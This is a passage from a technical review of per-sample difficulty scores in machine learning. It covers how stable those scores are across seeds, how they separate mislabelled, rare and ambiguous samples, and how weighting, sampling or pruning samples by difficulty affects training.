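Near-duplicates cause similar problems in text. *SCARV* (2026) studies how stable rankings are in text datasets that contain repeated or paraphrased samples. With a simple classifier based on word frequencies, rankings by loss had an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.81 on MRPC (pairs of possible paraphrases), 0.60 on SST-2 (film reviews) and only 0.33 on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The classifier probably learns little about the MNLI task, so its rankings there would mostly reflect noise.

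A stronger model gave much steadier rankings. When *SCARV* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, the correlation between seeds averaged 0.893 over four datasets and three scores (confidence, loss and margin). Taking the median over five seeds raised it to 0.944, and the best method of combining seeds, usually the mean, raised it to about 0.975. *SCARV*'s own method, which also pools scores within groups of similar texts, beat these simple combinations only with one or two seeds.

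The stability of scores also affects which samples are selected. On SST-2, when *SCARV* selected 30% of the samples by loss, the overlap between selections from different runs was 0.42 with single-seed scores and 0.62 with medians over seeds. But stability alone is no evidence that the groups or the scores are meaningful, because the pooled rankings stayed stable even when *SCARV* assigned texts to groups at random.

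Comparisons that include softmax entropy are still rare outside images. In the best one, by Angelov and colleagues, entropy agreed with cumulative loss on summaries but missed many confident errors in text classification. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead measures the entropy of the labels that several people gave the same sentence pair. This entropy's correlation with a summary of each sample's learning curve was about 0.30 for the language model RoBERTa and barely changed with the random seed or sentence length. With another fine-tuning method, IA³, the correlation fell to 0.11. Human disagreement is therefore related to what training-based scores measure but is far from a substitute for them.

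### Difficulty labels in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often measure a question's difficulty by its pass rate, which doesn't use the model's probabilities. The model answers the question several times, a program checks the answers, and the pass rate is the share that are correct. Questions with a pass rate below some threshold count as hard. The pass rate can change each time the model answers again, whereas a fixed network always gives the same loss on a fixed sample.

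Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, separated this sampling noise from real differences between training runs. They trained a small language model on 1,023 mathematics questions with five seeds and called a question hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They measured the overlap between two sets of hard questions as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 answers per question, the overlap was 0.751 between different training seeds and 0.798 between two evaluations of the same model. Resampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

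The noise is worst near the threshold. With eight answers, a question counts as hard only if all eight are wrong, so a question with a true pass rate of 0.1 is labeled hard 43% of the time. Chakma and colleagues estimate that two evaluations would have an overlap of 0.63 with 8 answers per question and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 answers, and 0.90 would take about 242, a projection beyond the range they measured.

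How the labels are combined across runs matters even more than the training seed. An earlier study had defined a set of "unlearnable" questions by removing any that earned no reward during training. When Chakma and colleagues applied this rule to each of their five runs separately, between 145 and 150 of 292 candidates remained. Removing questions that earned nothing in at least one run left 74, while removing only those that earned nothing in all five left 228.

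Pooling the answers before applying the threshold identifies hard questions more consistently than combining yes-or-no labels afterwards. Computing one pass rate from all 128 answers to each question gave an overlap of 0.877 between repeated evaluations. Splitting the same answers into four groups of 32, and calling a question hard only if all four groups agreed, gave 0.791.

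## Mislabelled, rare and ambiguous samples

Even a stable score doesn't show why a sample is hard. Four causes are common. A photograph of a bird may be labelled "dog". A dog may be labelled correctly but belong to a breed that appears only three times in the training set. A photograph may be so blurred that people also disagree about which of two classes it belongs to. Or an ordinary sample may depend on a pattern that the network learns late. Someone cleaning the dataset would want to relabel the bird and find more pictures of the rare breed, but the two photographs can have the same loss.

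### What the outputs can separate

A single output can show whether the network contradicts a sample's label or is undecided. The network gives 97% to a class other than D's label, but spreads its probability across classes for B and C. Loss minus entropy is large for D and slightly negative for B and C. EL2N, the averaged norm of the logit gradient, also ranks D highest, but with a smaller gap. D could be a mislabelled bird or a rare dog that looks like a bird, and none of these measures can distinguish the two cases.

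The history of p_y adds more. The data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues use its mean and its spread over epochs. Data-IQ, a related method in the benchmark by Seedat and colleagues, instead averages p_y(1 − p_y), which is large when the network stays undecided. Suppose we record p_y at four points in training:

| Sample | p_y over training | Mean | Variance | Average of p_y(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
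| Learned halfway | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| Between two classes | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Wrong label, never memorised | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Wrong label, memorised late | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.173 | 0.020 |
| Rare, learned late | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.173 | 0.020 |

The slow sample and the ambiguous one have the same mean but differ completely in the other two columns. These columns always add up to c(1 − c), where c is the mean, so for a given mean, a higher value in one means a lower value in the other.

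The last two rows are identical, so the rare dog and the mislabelled bird are hard to tell apart. In practice, a network often learns the rare dog somewhat earlier, because training on other pictures of its breed also helps it classify this one, while training on correctly labelled birds works against the wrong label. If the dog is the only one of its breed in the training set, it gets no such help, and its history may look just like that of a mislabelled sample.

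The scores separate mislabelled, rare and ambiguous samples best in the middle of training, when the network has learned the common patterns but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

### The samples with the highest EL2N

Paul and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring samples are the most useful. They sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained a ResNet-18 on a window of 40% of the data, which they moved in steps from the easy end to the hard end. Accuracy rose until the window included the highest-scoring samples. The best window left out roughly the 500 hardest photographs, about 1% of the training set. When they gave 10% of the photographs random labels, the best window shifted towards easier samples and left out more of the hardest ones.

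Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation on the clean data. According to an audit that Seedat and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.5% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. If the rate is the same in the training set, fewer than 250 of its 50,000 photographs are mislabelled, so at least half of the 500 would have correct labels. This fits what Paul and colleagues saw in the highest-scoring images, which included atypical members of a class, odd angles and unusual backgrounds as well as doubtful labels.

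They also found a signal that distinguishes the most extreme samples from other hard ones. For groups of 100 samples with neighbouring scores, they measured how fast the relations between the samples' logit gradients changed between epochs. The change was faster for groups with higher EL2N, as expected if hard samples drive the learning. With 10% random labels, however, it dropped sharply for the groups with the highest EL2N. They guess that the network stops making progress on samples that are too hard to fit. The signal could in principle help to find wrong labels, but they measured it on groups, and it requires comparing gradients between samples.

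Leaving out the highest-scoring samples is risky when some of them are rare but valid. Paul and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman showing that a network sometimes has to memorise the only sample from a subgroup to classify similar test samples correctly. They advise caution about dropping high-scoring samples without a validation set. It is also unclear whether EL2N identifies these rare samples. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between EL2N and measured memorisation, although the later work mentioned in the previous section found a strong one.

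### Finding wrong labels with the area under the margin

The area under the margin (AUM), the average logit margin over the first part of training, was designed to identify mislabelled samples. Ranking samples by AUM doesn't provide a cutoff, and the right one differs between datasets. To set it, Pleiss and colleagues take N/(c + 1) random samples from a dataset of N samples and c classes and assign them to an extra, fictitious class. The network can fit these "threshold samples" only by memorising them, much as it would a wrong label. Any other sample whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs counts as mislabelled. A second run with different threshold samples checks the ones reassigned in the first. Because each run stops about halfway, the two together take about as long as training one network normally.

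At high rates of uniform label noise, precision (the share of flagged samples that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled samples that are flagged) were both consistently at least 90%. Mislabelled samples were harder to identify at low noise rates on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the test error of a ResNet-32 trained on the noisy data, on the data left after cleaning, and on only the correctly labelled samples.

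| Training data | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.3% | 83.4% | 62.5% | 91.8% |
| After removal by AUM | 12.5% | 45.6% | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Correct labels only | 9.7% | 12.6% | 39.0% | 55.1% |

At 40% label noise, training on the cleaned data worked nearly as well as training on perfectly labelled data. At 20% noise on CIFAR-100 it worked better, with an error of 34.5% against 35.5%, probably because the method also removed correctly labelled samples that did more harm than good.

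Removing samples with a low AUM also helps on ordinary datasets. On WebVision50, about 100,000 images from web searches, Pleiss and colleagues flagged 17.8% of the samples, and removing them lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On the standard CIFAR-100 they removed 13% and the error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%, whereas removing random samples only raised it. The audit figures cast doubt on their belief that the method mostly removes mislabelled samples. AUM flagged 3.0% of CIFAR-10, at least six times the audited share of wrong labels, and 2.7% of ImageNet, where the same line of work finds that more than 5% of labels are wrong. A low AUM therefore seems to indicate a harmful or ambiguous sample as often as a mislabelled one, which is fine for cleaning a training set but not for counting its errors.

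The method can miss mislabelled samples when the errors are systematic. Suppose 40% of birds have the label "dog" and the network's outputs match these frequencies. Every bird gets probabilities of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so a mislabelled bird has a logit margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. A bird in the fake class gets a probability of about 0.09 for that class and 0.55 for "bird", so its margin is −1.79. The mislabelled bird's margin is well above this, so the method misses it. If the same 40% of wrong labels were spread evenly over nine classes, the mislabelled bird's margin would be −2.60 and the method would flag it.

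When label errors always went to one neighbouring class, precision and recall in detecting them were high at a noise rate of 20%, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, cleaning the data reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that so much systematic noise is common in practice, and their results on web images give this some support.

Some methods look for wrong labels in text data without using any training history. Wu describes one that identifies noisy labels from the predictions on slightly altered copies of each sample, and another that has a language model judge the labels.

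### Testing scores on separate kinds of hardness

Most scores have been proposed with little supporting evidence. Seedat and colleagues reviewed 18 methods and found that only five had been tested quantitatively on detecting uniformly mislabelled samples, one on detecting mislabelling that depends on the sample, and none on detecting rare but valid samples. The usual evidence was a few flagged images, or better accuracy after removing the flagged samples.

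Their benchmark creates the hard samples on purpose, so the right answer is known. It distinguishes three broad kinds:

- *Mislabelled* samples keep their input but get a wrong label: a random class, a class drawn from uneven probabilities, a neighbouring class (a 3 labelled 2), or a class that people plausibly confuse with the true one (a car labelled "truck").
- *Outliers* keep their label but have an input from outside the data. They are near if the image has added noise or an altered texture, and far if it comes from another dataset, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph among handwritten digits.
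- *Atypical* samples are unusual but valid, such as an object partly cut off by the edge of the image or magnified to twice its size.

The benchmark covers 13 methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two networks, three random seeds and different shares of hard samples, giving over 14,000 combinations. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of hard samples for a random one.

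Random mislabelling and far outliers were much easier to find than plausible mislabelling and atypical samples. This is awkward, since random mislabelling is the case that most papers test and plausible mislabelling is the case that people actually produce. The families of methods differed as follows:

| Family | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label's probability or margin over training | Data maps, Data-IQ, AUM | Best overall across the kinds of hardness |
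| Gradients | GraNd | Good with few hard samples, clearly weaker with many |
| Distance to the class average in feature space | Prototypicality | Very strong on plausible mislabelling, suited to altered inputs |
| Change in output when the input changes slightly | ALLSH | Suited to altered inputs, less to wrong labels |

Differences between methods of the same family were not statistically significant, so the choice between data maps and Data-IQ, for example, hardly matters. All methods did worse as the share of hard samples approached one half. On a set of chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked, the methods ranked differently and their ranking varied more, but the main findings held, and many of the same methods were statistically indistinguishable.

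The table's advice on distance-based methods has an exception. Seedat and colleagues recommend these methods mainly for shifts in the inputs and not for mislabelling, but they also single out one of them, prototypicality, as very strong on plausible mislabelling. This makes sense because a car labelled "truck" still lies among the cars in feature space, so its distance from the truck average reveals the wrong label.

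The comparison is probably unfair to GraNd and EL2N. The benchmark includes only methods that don't need repeated training, so it presumably took both scores from a single noisy run instead of averaging them over ten. The benchmark's stability test supports this, since scores based on probabilities, margins, losses or feature distances were the most consistent between runs.

The test of plausible mislabelling may also be flawed. The benchmark's tutorial code swaps labels using a table that maps two classes in each dataset to themselves (the digits 0 and 4 in MNIST, and frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10). If the main experiments used the same table, up to a fifth of the "mislabelled" samples kept their correct labels, and no method could have found them. Part of the gap between plausible and random mislabelling would then be an artefact.

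The bigger limitation for our purpose is that each test mixes one kind of hard sample with ordinary ones. A high result therefore shows that a score separates wrong labels from normal samples, but not that it separates them from rare ones. Seedat and colleagues did combine near outliers with plausible mislabelling in one extra experiment, and methods that had handled both kinds separately also did well on the mixture, but the task was again to find everything hard, whatever the cause. They acknowledge that no method in the benchmark can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Photographs that have been cut off or magnified are also a rather special kind of rare sample, so results on them are weak evidence about a class with five images.

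### Expected error over many training sets

If every score catches only some causes of difficulty, we can look for a quantity that rises with all of them. Zhou and colleagues propose the expected error introduced in the margin section, which is the average loss on a sample over models trained on different random training sets. They split it into bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and variance, which measures how far individual predictions scatter around that average.

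They then connect the expected error to four factors. For noise, they prove that a wrong label raises a sample's expected error if the model would otherwise classify the sample correctly more than half the time. Noise in the input can go either way, since a disturbance that happens to push the output towards the label makes the sample easier. For imbalance, they show that if the largest class has more than e (about 2.7) times as many samples as the smallest, the average p_y is higher in the large class. This holds for a classifier that is close to optimal for total error. Margin and uncertainty enter through a single formula. If a sample's margin over the training sets follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the loss is exp(−margin), then

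expected error = exp(−μ + σ²/2)

A sample whose margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.15, while one whose margin has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5 has an expected error of 0.42.

The formula relies heavily on the margins being normally distributed. The earlier sample, with margins of 5, 4, −1, 5 and −2, has a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 9.36, so the formula gives 11.9, while the actual average loss is 2.03. The margins fall into two clusters, right and wrong, but the assumed normal distribution includes a tail of very large errors that never occurred. Zhou and colleagues checked skewness and kurtosis on CIFAR-10 and found no significant departure from normality, but such a check easily misses departures when there are few models per sample.

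#### Model uncertainty and data noise

Splitting the expected error into bias and variance may be more useful than the total. The variance captures model uncertainty, which is disagreement between models trained on different data, and more data can reduce it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the bias captures data noise, such as a wrong label or a blurred image, which remains however many models we train. If a bird is mislabelled "dog", every model gives "dog" a low probability, so the bias is high and the variance low. A rare dog has a high variance if some training sets help models recognise it and others don't. Accordingly, on CIFAR-10, model uncertainty and expected error rose together for some samples and moved in opposite directions for others.

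On this basis they criticise the loss and the gradient norm for measuring mainly bias. The criticism is fair for a loss from one run, which can't show how much the prediction would vary. It is weaker for EL2N over ten runs, because averaging each run's error includes the variation between runs, though not the variation between training sets, since all the runs share one. They also cite a finding that loss can't separate clean from mislabelled samples, "especially for uniform label noise". The results of Gui and colleagues suggest the opposite, since comparing losses class by class improved selection mainly when the noise was between similar classes.

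### Difficulty as model complexity, and what it costs

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, start from the idea that simple models can handle easy samples. For a fixed type of network, a more complex model usually has less bias and more variance, so the expected error first falls and then rises with complexity. They assume that this holds for each sample separately, and define a sample's difficulty as the model complexity at which its expected error is lowest. They divide this by the best complexity for the whole dataset, and count a sample as hard if the resulting coefficient is above 1.

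The definition is appealing, but nobody can compute it directly. There is no agreed way to measure a neural network's complexity, and finding the minimum would require training many models at every setting. Zhu and colleagues therefore use expected error at a single setting, because it tends to rise with the best complexity. They argue for this link from earlier literature and a small regression example, and leave a proof for later. To estimate the error, they split the training data into six parts, train on all but one, leaving out each part in turn, and repeat this five times. The score is the bias over the resulting 30 models plus a weighted variance.

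The formulas don't quite do this as printed. They define the average prediction as a geometric mean without rescaling, so the bias equals the average loss of the 30 models. That is already the whole expected error, so adding the variance counts the models' disagreement twice. The variance also isn't zero when the models agree. If all 30 output (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.693, purely because the sample is ambiguous, so the variance still mixes model uncertainty with data noise.

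The score still finds wrong labels well. On CIFAR-10 with 20% flip noise, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 97.5%, against 92.6% for co-teaching, which trains two networks, and 92.3% for O2UNet, which averages the loss over a cycle of underfitting and overfitting. However, the test gave every method roughly the right number of samples to flag. The score's F1 of 95.8% at 60% noise is hard to believe. When most images of a class carry the same wrong label, a network should learn that label as the normal one, and the correctly labelled minority should look hard. Flagging the hardest 60% would then give an F1 of about 33%, almost exactly O2UNet's result.

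Zhu and colleagues trained thirty ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 in 11.11 hours on one GPU and 2.83 hours on four. That is little compute for a dataset of 50,000 images, particularly if many later runs use the scores. Training thirty large language models this way is infeasible, since developers can barely afford to pretrain one. The usual stand-ins for difficulty that Wu lists for language models, such as loss and perplexity, all take much less compute. Uncertainty is also used as a stand-in, measured by the entropy of the predictions, the consistency of repeated answers or the confidence that the model reports. Wu notes that both label noise and difficulty raise the entropy, so a high value doesn't show which is the cause. Repeated answers don't show this either, because they all come from one set of weights and can't show how the model would have answered after training on different data.

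## Weighting, sampling and dropping samples by their scores

A difficulty score affects training only if it changes how much each sample counts. The most common way to do this is to multiply each sample's loss by a weight w_i before taking the average:

weighted loss = (w_1 · loss_1 + w_2 · loss_2 + … + w_N · loss_N) / N

If the weight is a fixed number, it scales the sample's gradient without changing its direction. A weight of 0.1 shortens the logit gradient of sample D from 1.379 to 0.138, about the length of A's, but D still pushes the network towards class 1. In plain gradient descent, doubling every weight is the same as doubling the learning rate, so many schemes rescale the weights in each batch to average 1.

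Sampling and dropping have much the same effect as weighting. A sample that appears in twice as many batches counts, on average, like one with a weight of 2, and dropping a sample is like giving it a weight of 0. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for training language models, cites earlier work that treats all data selection as weighting with zeros and ones.

### Hard-first rules

The best-known hard-first rule is focal loss. It comes from object detection, where easy background boxes far outnumber the objects, and it multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p_y:

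focal loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ · ln p_y

With γ = 2, the extra factor is 0.01 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.36 for C and 0.96 for D, which raises D's share of the four samples' total loss from 68% to 87%.

This factor isn't the weight on the gradient, because it depends on p_y and so training differentiates it too. For any loss f that depends only on p_y, the logit gradient is the usual p − t multiplied by

effective weight = −p_y · f′(p_y)

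Cross-entropy has f′ = −1/p_y, so every sample gets a weight of 1. Focal loss with γ = 2 gives effective weights of 0.03 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.80 for C and 1.11 for D. It therefore shrinks A's gradient about 35-fold, while the factor (1 − p_y)² alone would shrink it 100-fold. It slightly increases D's gradient.

Other rules compute the weight from the gradient norm. Santiago, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *LOW*, look for the weights that lower the loss most in one step. To a first approximation, a step on sample j lowers its own loss by η · w_j · G_j, where G_j is the squared norm of its gradient. Maximising this alone would give all the weight in a batch to one sample, so they add a penalty, λ times the squared distance of the weights from 1. If no weight hits the lower limit of zero, the solution is

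w_j = 1 + (G_j − average G in the batch) / 2λ

Santiago and colleagues use the logit gradient in place of the full gradient, which avoids an extra backward pass. For A to D the squared norms are 0.015, 0.555, 0.540 and 1.901, so with λ = 1 the weights are 0.63, 0.90, 0.89 and 1.57. If λ falls below about 0.37, A's weight reaches zero. They report better accuracy than conventional weighting on handwritten digits, CIFAR and two sets of skin-lesion images, and the evidence for the method is clearest on imbalanced data. The derivation includes only a sample's effect on its own loss, so D gets the largest weight even if its label is wrong and a step on it makes every other prediction worse.

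### Sampling by gradient norm

Gradient norms can also set the probability of drawing each sample. The norms of the logit gradients of A to D add up to 2.981, so sampling in proportion to them draws A 4% of the time, B and C about 25% each, and D 46%, which favours hard samples. Importance sampling, the classical version of the idea, corrects for the unequal rates by dividing each drawn sample's gradient by N times its probability. This gives A a weight of 6.1 and D a weight of 0.54, so every drawn sample contributes a gradient of the same length, 0.745.

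With the correction, the average step is exactly the same as under uniform sampling, but individual steps are less noisy. The mean squared length of a single-sample gradient falls from 0.753 to 0.555. Corrected sampling can therefore speed up training without changing the objective. Uncorrected sampling does change it, much as giving hard samples more weight does.

The exact method needs the current gradient norm of every training sample before every step, which Santiago and colleagues call computationally infeasible for deep networks. Practical versions use approximations that take less computation, or norms from earlier epochs. Old norms are less reliable with data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips each image, because they were computed on a different version of the image.

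### Easy-first rules

Self-paced learning is the simplest easy-first rule. It chooses the network's weights and the sample weights together, with each w_i between 0 and 1, to minimise

Σ w_i · loss_i − λ · Σ w_i

Each sample contributes w_i · (loss_i − λ), so the best choice is w_i = 1 if the loss is below λ and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.85 the network trains on A and B, and with λ = 1 it also trains on C. The threshold λ rises during training to include harder samples. Santiago and colleagues object that such all-or-nothing weights may overfit the network to easy samples early on.

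Some loss functions designed for noisy labels weight samples implicitly. Ou and Zhang show this by splitting each sample's gradient into a direction, the gradient of the soft margin, and a size, which acts as the sample's weight. For cross-entropy, the size is 1 − p_y. For the mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 − p_y, it is p_y(1 − p_y). Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p_y^q)/q, lies between the two, with a size of p_y^q(1 − p_y).

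Dividing by the size for cross-entropy gives the effective weights defined above, which are p_y and p_y^q. Both fall as a sample gets harder:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| LOW, λ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.57 |
| Self-paced learning, λ = 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
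| Mean absolute error | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Ou and Zhang describe robust losses as favouring samples of moderate difficulty. The mean absolute error gives hard samples less weight than cross-entropy does, and easy samples already have small gradients under cross-entropy. The size of the gradient under the mean absolute error, p_y(1 − p_y), is therefore largest at p_y = 0.5.

Mean absolute error trains poorly when there are many classes. At the start of training on 100 classes, p_y is about 0.01 for nearly every sample, so the loss multiplies every gradient by about 0.01 and the network hardly learns. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Ou and Zhang measured a test accuracy of 9.85% for mean absolute error, against 71.02% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, at 91.93% and 92.96%. Adapting the weighting function to the number of classes made the badly underfitting losses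 competitive. They also found that changing only the learning-rate schedule could make robust losses vulnerable to label noise, or make cross-entropy look robust. How well an easy-first rule resists noise therefore depends partly on how long and how fast the network trains.

### Crowded ranges, and which samples to favour

The gradient harmonizing mechanism, which Li and colleagues proposed for object detection, is neither hard-first nor easy-first. It divides the range of g, the size of a single output's gradient, into M equal intervals and gives each sample the weight

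N / (M × number of samples in its interval)

Suppose there are 10,000 boxes and ten equal intervals of g. If 9,000 boxes have g below 0.1, 100 have g between 0.4 and 0.5, and 300 have g above 0.9, their weights are 0.11, 10 and 3.3. The rule reduces the weight of the easy majority, as focal loss does, but it also gives the extreme samples, many of which may be outliers, less weight than those between 0.4 and 0.5.

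Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, call this scheme medium-first and derive all such choices from one formula. If d is difficulty, the ideal weight is

w(d) = share of samples at difficulty d in the ideal training set / share in the actual one

If the ideal set is a third easy, a third medium and a third hard, but the actual shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, dividing each ideal share by the actual share gives weights of 0.48, 1.67 and 3.33. This is a hard-first rule. Reversing the actual shares gives an easy-first rule, and an excess of medium samples gives a rule that favours both easy and hard ones. Because losses change during training, the best difficulty to favour can change too, but existing schemes usually favour the same one throughout.

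In the 15 published schemes that Zhou and Wu list, the choice between hard-first and easy-first closely follows the kind of data. Seven of the eight schemes designed for imbalanced data are hard-first, because the large classes supply too many easy samples. Both schemes designed for noisy labels are easy-first, because lower weights on suspicious samples limit the damage they do. Of the five designed for standard data, three are hard-first and two are easy-first.

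The formula fits these cases well, but it can't determine the weights in a new case because the ideal distribution is, as Zhou and Wu concede, nearly impossible to infer. It also explains noise less naturally than imbalance. If 10% of the labels are wrong, hard samples aren't necessarily overrepresented. The mislabelled ones deserve low weights because their labels are wrong, and a formula based only on difficulty can't account for that. In practice, Zhou and Wu propose a weighting function that can switch between the four modes, with validation data to help choose.

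### Learning the weights

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) learns the weighting rule instead of setting it by hand, using a small network that takes a sample's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, which is enough to approximate almost any curve, so the weight can rise or fall with the loss. It learns from a small extra set of clean, balanced samples, with ten images per class in the experiments on long-tailed data.

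In each training step, the classifier first takes a trial step on a batch of training data, using the current sample weights. The weighting network is then adjusted to reduce the trial classifier's loss on clean samples, and the classifier takes the real step with the new sample weights. The adjustment raises a training sample's weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient of the clean samples, and lowers it if the directions conflict. A bird labelled "dog" has a gradient that conflicts with those of the clean bird samples, so its weight tends to fall.

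The learned weight rose with the loss under class imbalance, where the largest class had 100 times as many samples as the smallest, and fell with the loss under 40% uniform label noise, which matches the two traditions. This is good evidence that the best direction depends on the data, since nobody specified which problem the data had. Shu and colleagues also compared the method with a classifier fine-tuned on the same clean images, a sensible control because the extra data is useful on its own.

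The method's main limitation is that its weighting network takes only the loss as input, so a mislabelled bird and a rare dog with the same loss get the same weight. If a dataset is both long-tailed and noisy, a single weighting curve has to compromise between rare and mislabelled samples. *MetaInfoNet* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on data in which 40% of the labels were flipped to another class. Many weights were close to the extremes, and some mislabelled samples got high weights. The paper attributes this to the overconfidence of cross-entropy. Giving the weighting network the logits and label instead removed the extremes but still left some mislabelled samples with high weights. The paper's own method, which compresses the logits before using them, separated clean and mislabelled samples better.

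Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, replace the weighting network with three numbers, α, δ and β. Let m be the largest probability in the softmax output and σ the sigmoid function. The weight is the sum of three terms:

- easy term: σ(α · p_y − m)
- hard term: σ(m − β · p_y)
- moderate term: exp(−(δ · p_y − m)² / 2)

The three numbers must satisfy α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1. If all are 1, the weights of A to D are 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.64, which is a mild easy-first rule. If α = 10, δ = 6 and β = 2, the weights are 1.29, 1.47, 1.51 and 1.73, which is a mild hard-first rule.

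The rule can't reduce the relative weight of a mislabelled sample much further than this. For a confident error, with p_y near 0 and m near 1, the weight is about 1.61 whatever the three numbers are. For a confident correct prediction, it lies between 1 and 2.5. A mislabelled sample that the network confidently contradicts therefore always gets at least about 0.64 times the weight of an easy one, whereas generalized cross-entropy cuts D's weight to a fifteenth of A's. Every weight is at least 1, so with plain gradient descent the rule also raises the effective learning rate.

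After each training batch, LiLAW (Moturu and colleagues) adjusts its three parameters with one gradient step on a validation batch, which may contain wrong labels. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy on general and medical images and on Clothing-1M, with larger gains when there is more noise. But the validation step minimises the weighted loss with the classifier held fixed, which it can do simply by lowering the weights. According to the printed formulas, the weighted loss always rises with α and falls with β, so apart from weight decay the step can only lower α and raise β, and the validation data affects only how fast. In Meta-Weight-Net, by contrast, the loss on clean data is unweighted and depends on the weights only through a trial update of the classifier. LiLAW's gains may be real, but they are better evidence that a gentle schedule of weights helps than that the method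 learns which samples matter from noisy validation data.

### Dropping half the data

Paul and colleagues pruned the CIFAR training sets by discarding the samples with the lowest EL2N scores early in training, then trained networks from new random weights on the rest. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on half the samples matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of networks trained on the full set. On CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the samples lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The same amount of pruning on CIFAR-10 also worked for ResNet-50, a much deeper network than ResNet-18.

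At extreme pruning levels, accuracy fell sharply with both EL2N and GraNd. Paul and colleagues suspect poor coverage of the ordinary samples, which Zheng and colleagues also suspected for AUM and the forgetting score. Giving the easy samples a low weight instead of dropping them would avoid this problem, since the network would still see them, but it would save no computation.

How much computation pruning saves depends on how often the pruned set is reused. Computing the scores takes about as many steps as one full training run. If a network trained on half the data takes half as many steps, two such runs save about as many steps as the scoring took. For a single model, it is quicker to train on the full dataset.

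Duplicating slowly learned samples can also help. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, train a network for a few epochs and split each class into two clusters by the network's outputs. They add a second copy of every sample in the cluster with the higher average loss, which gives those samples a weight of 2, then restart training from the beginning. This improved test accuracy on several standard image datasets, even when combined with a better optimiser and stronger data augmentation. The data was clean, so the result supports giving hard samples more weight only where high losses don't come from wrong labels.

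### Weights in networks that fit all their data

Classical statistics uses weights to control where a simple model makes its unavoidable errors. A general objection to all these rules is that a large network can fit every training sample, so it may not have to accept errors on some samples to fit others. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this objection in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* with a network that distinguished cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs.

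Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network predicted each class. The effect faded, and for most of the weight ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their random seed. The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds and the second uses single networks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the weights didn't cause much extra disagreement. The weights also lost their effect when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

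A short calculation shows why. When a sample's margin m is large, its loss is close to exp(−m), and

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A sample's weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in its margin. A weight of 256 shifts the margin by 5.5, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Without a penalty on large network weights, margins keep growing after the network classifies every sample correctly, so the shift matters less and less.

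Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that a linear classifier trained on linearly separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary whatever the sample weights. The weights affect only the speed of convergence, which is fastest when samples near the boundary have large weights. But their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Because real training stops well before the limit, weights that have no effect there may still matter at epoch 200.

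If no boundary separates the data, the sample weights also change the final solution. The same is effectively true when something stops the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization (a penalty on large network weights) and batch normalization restored some of the sample weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not. Most image classifiers use the first two, and Shu and colleagues trained theirs with a standard penalty on large network weights. The objection is therefore strongest for networks trained for a very long time without such a penalty, and less serious for the usual training methods. Byrd and Lipton also note that, with regularization, the effect of a sample weight depends on how strong the regularization is, which people choose for other reasons.

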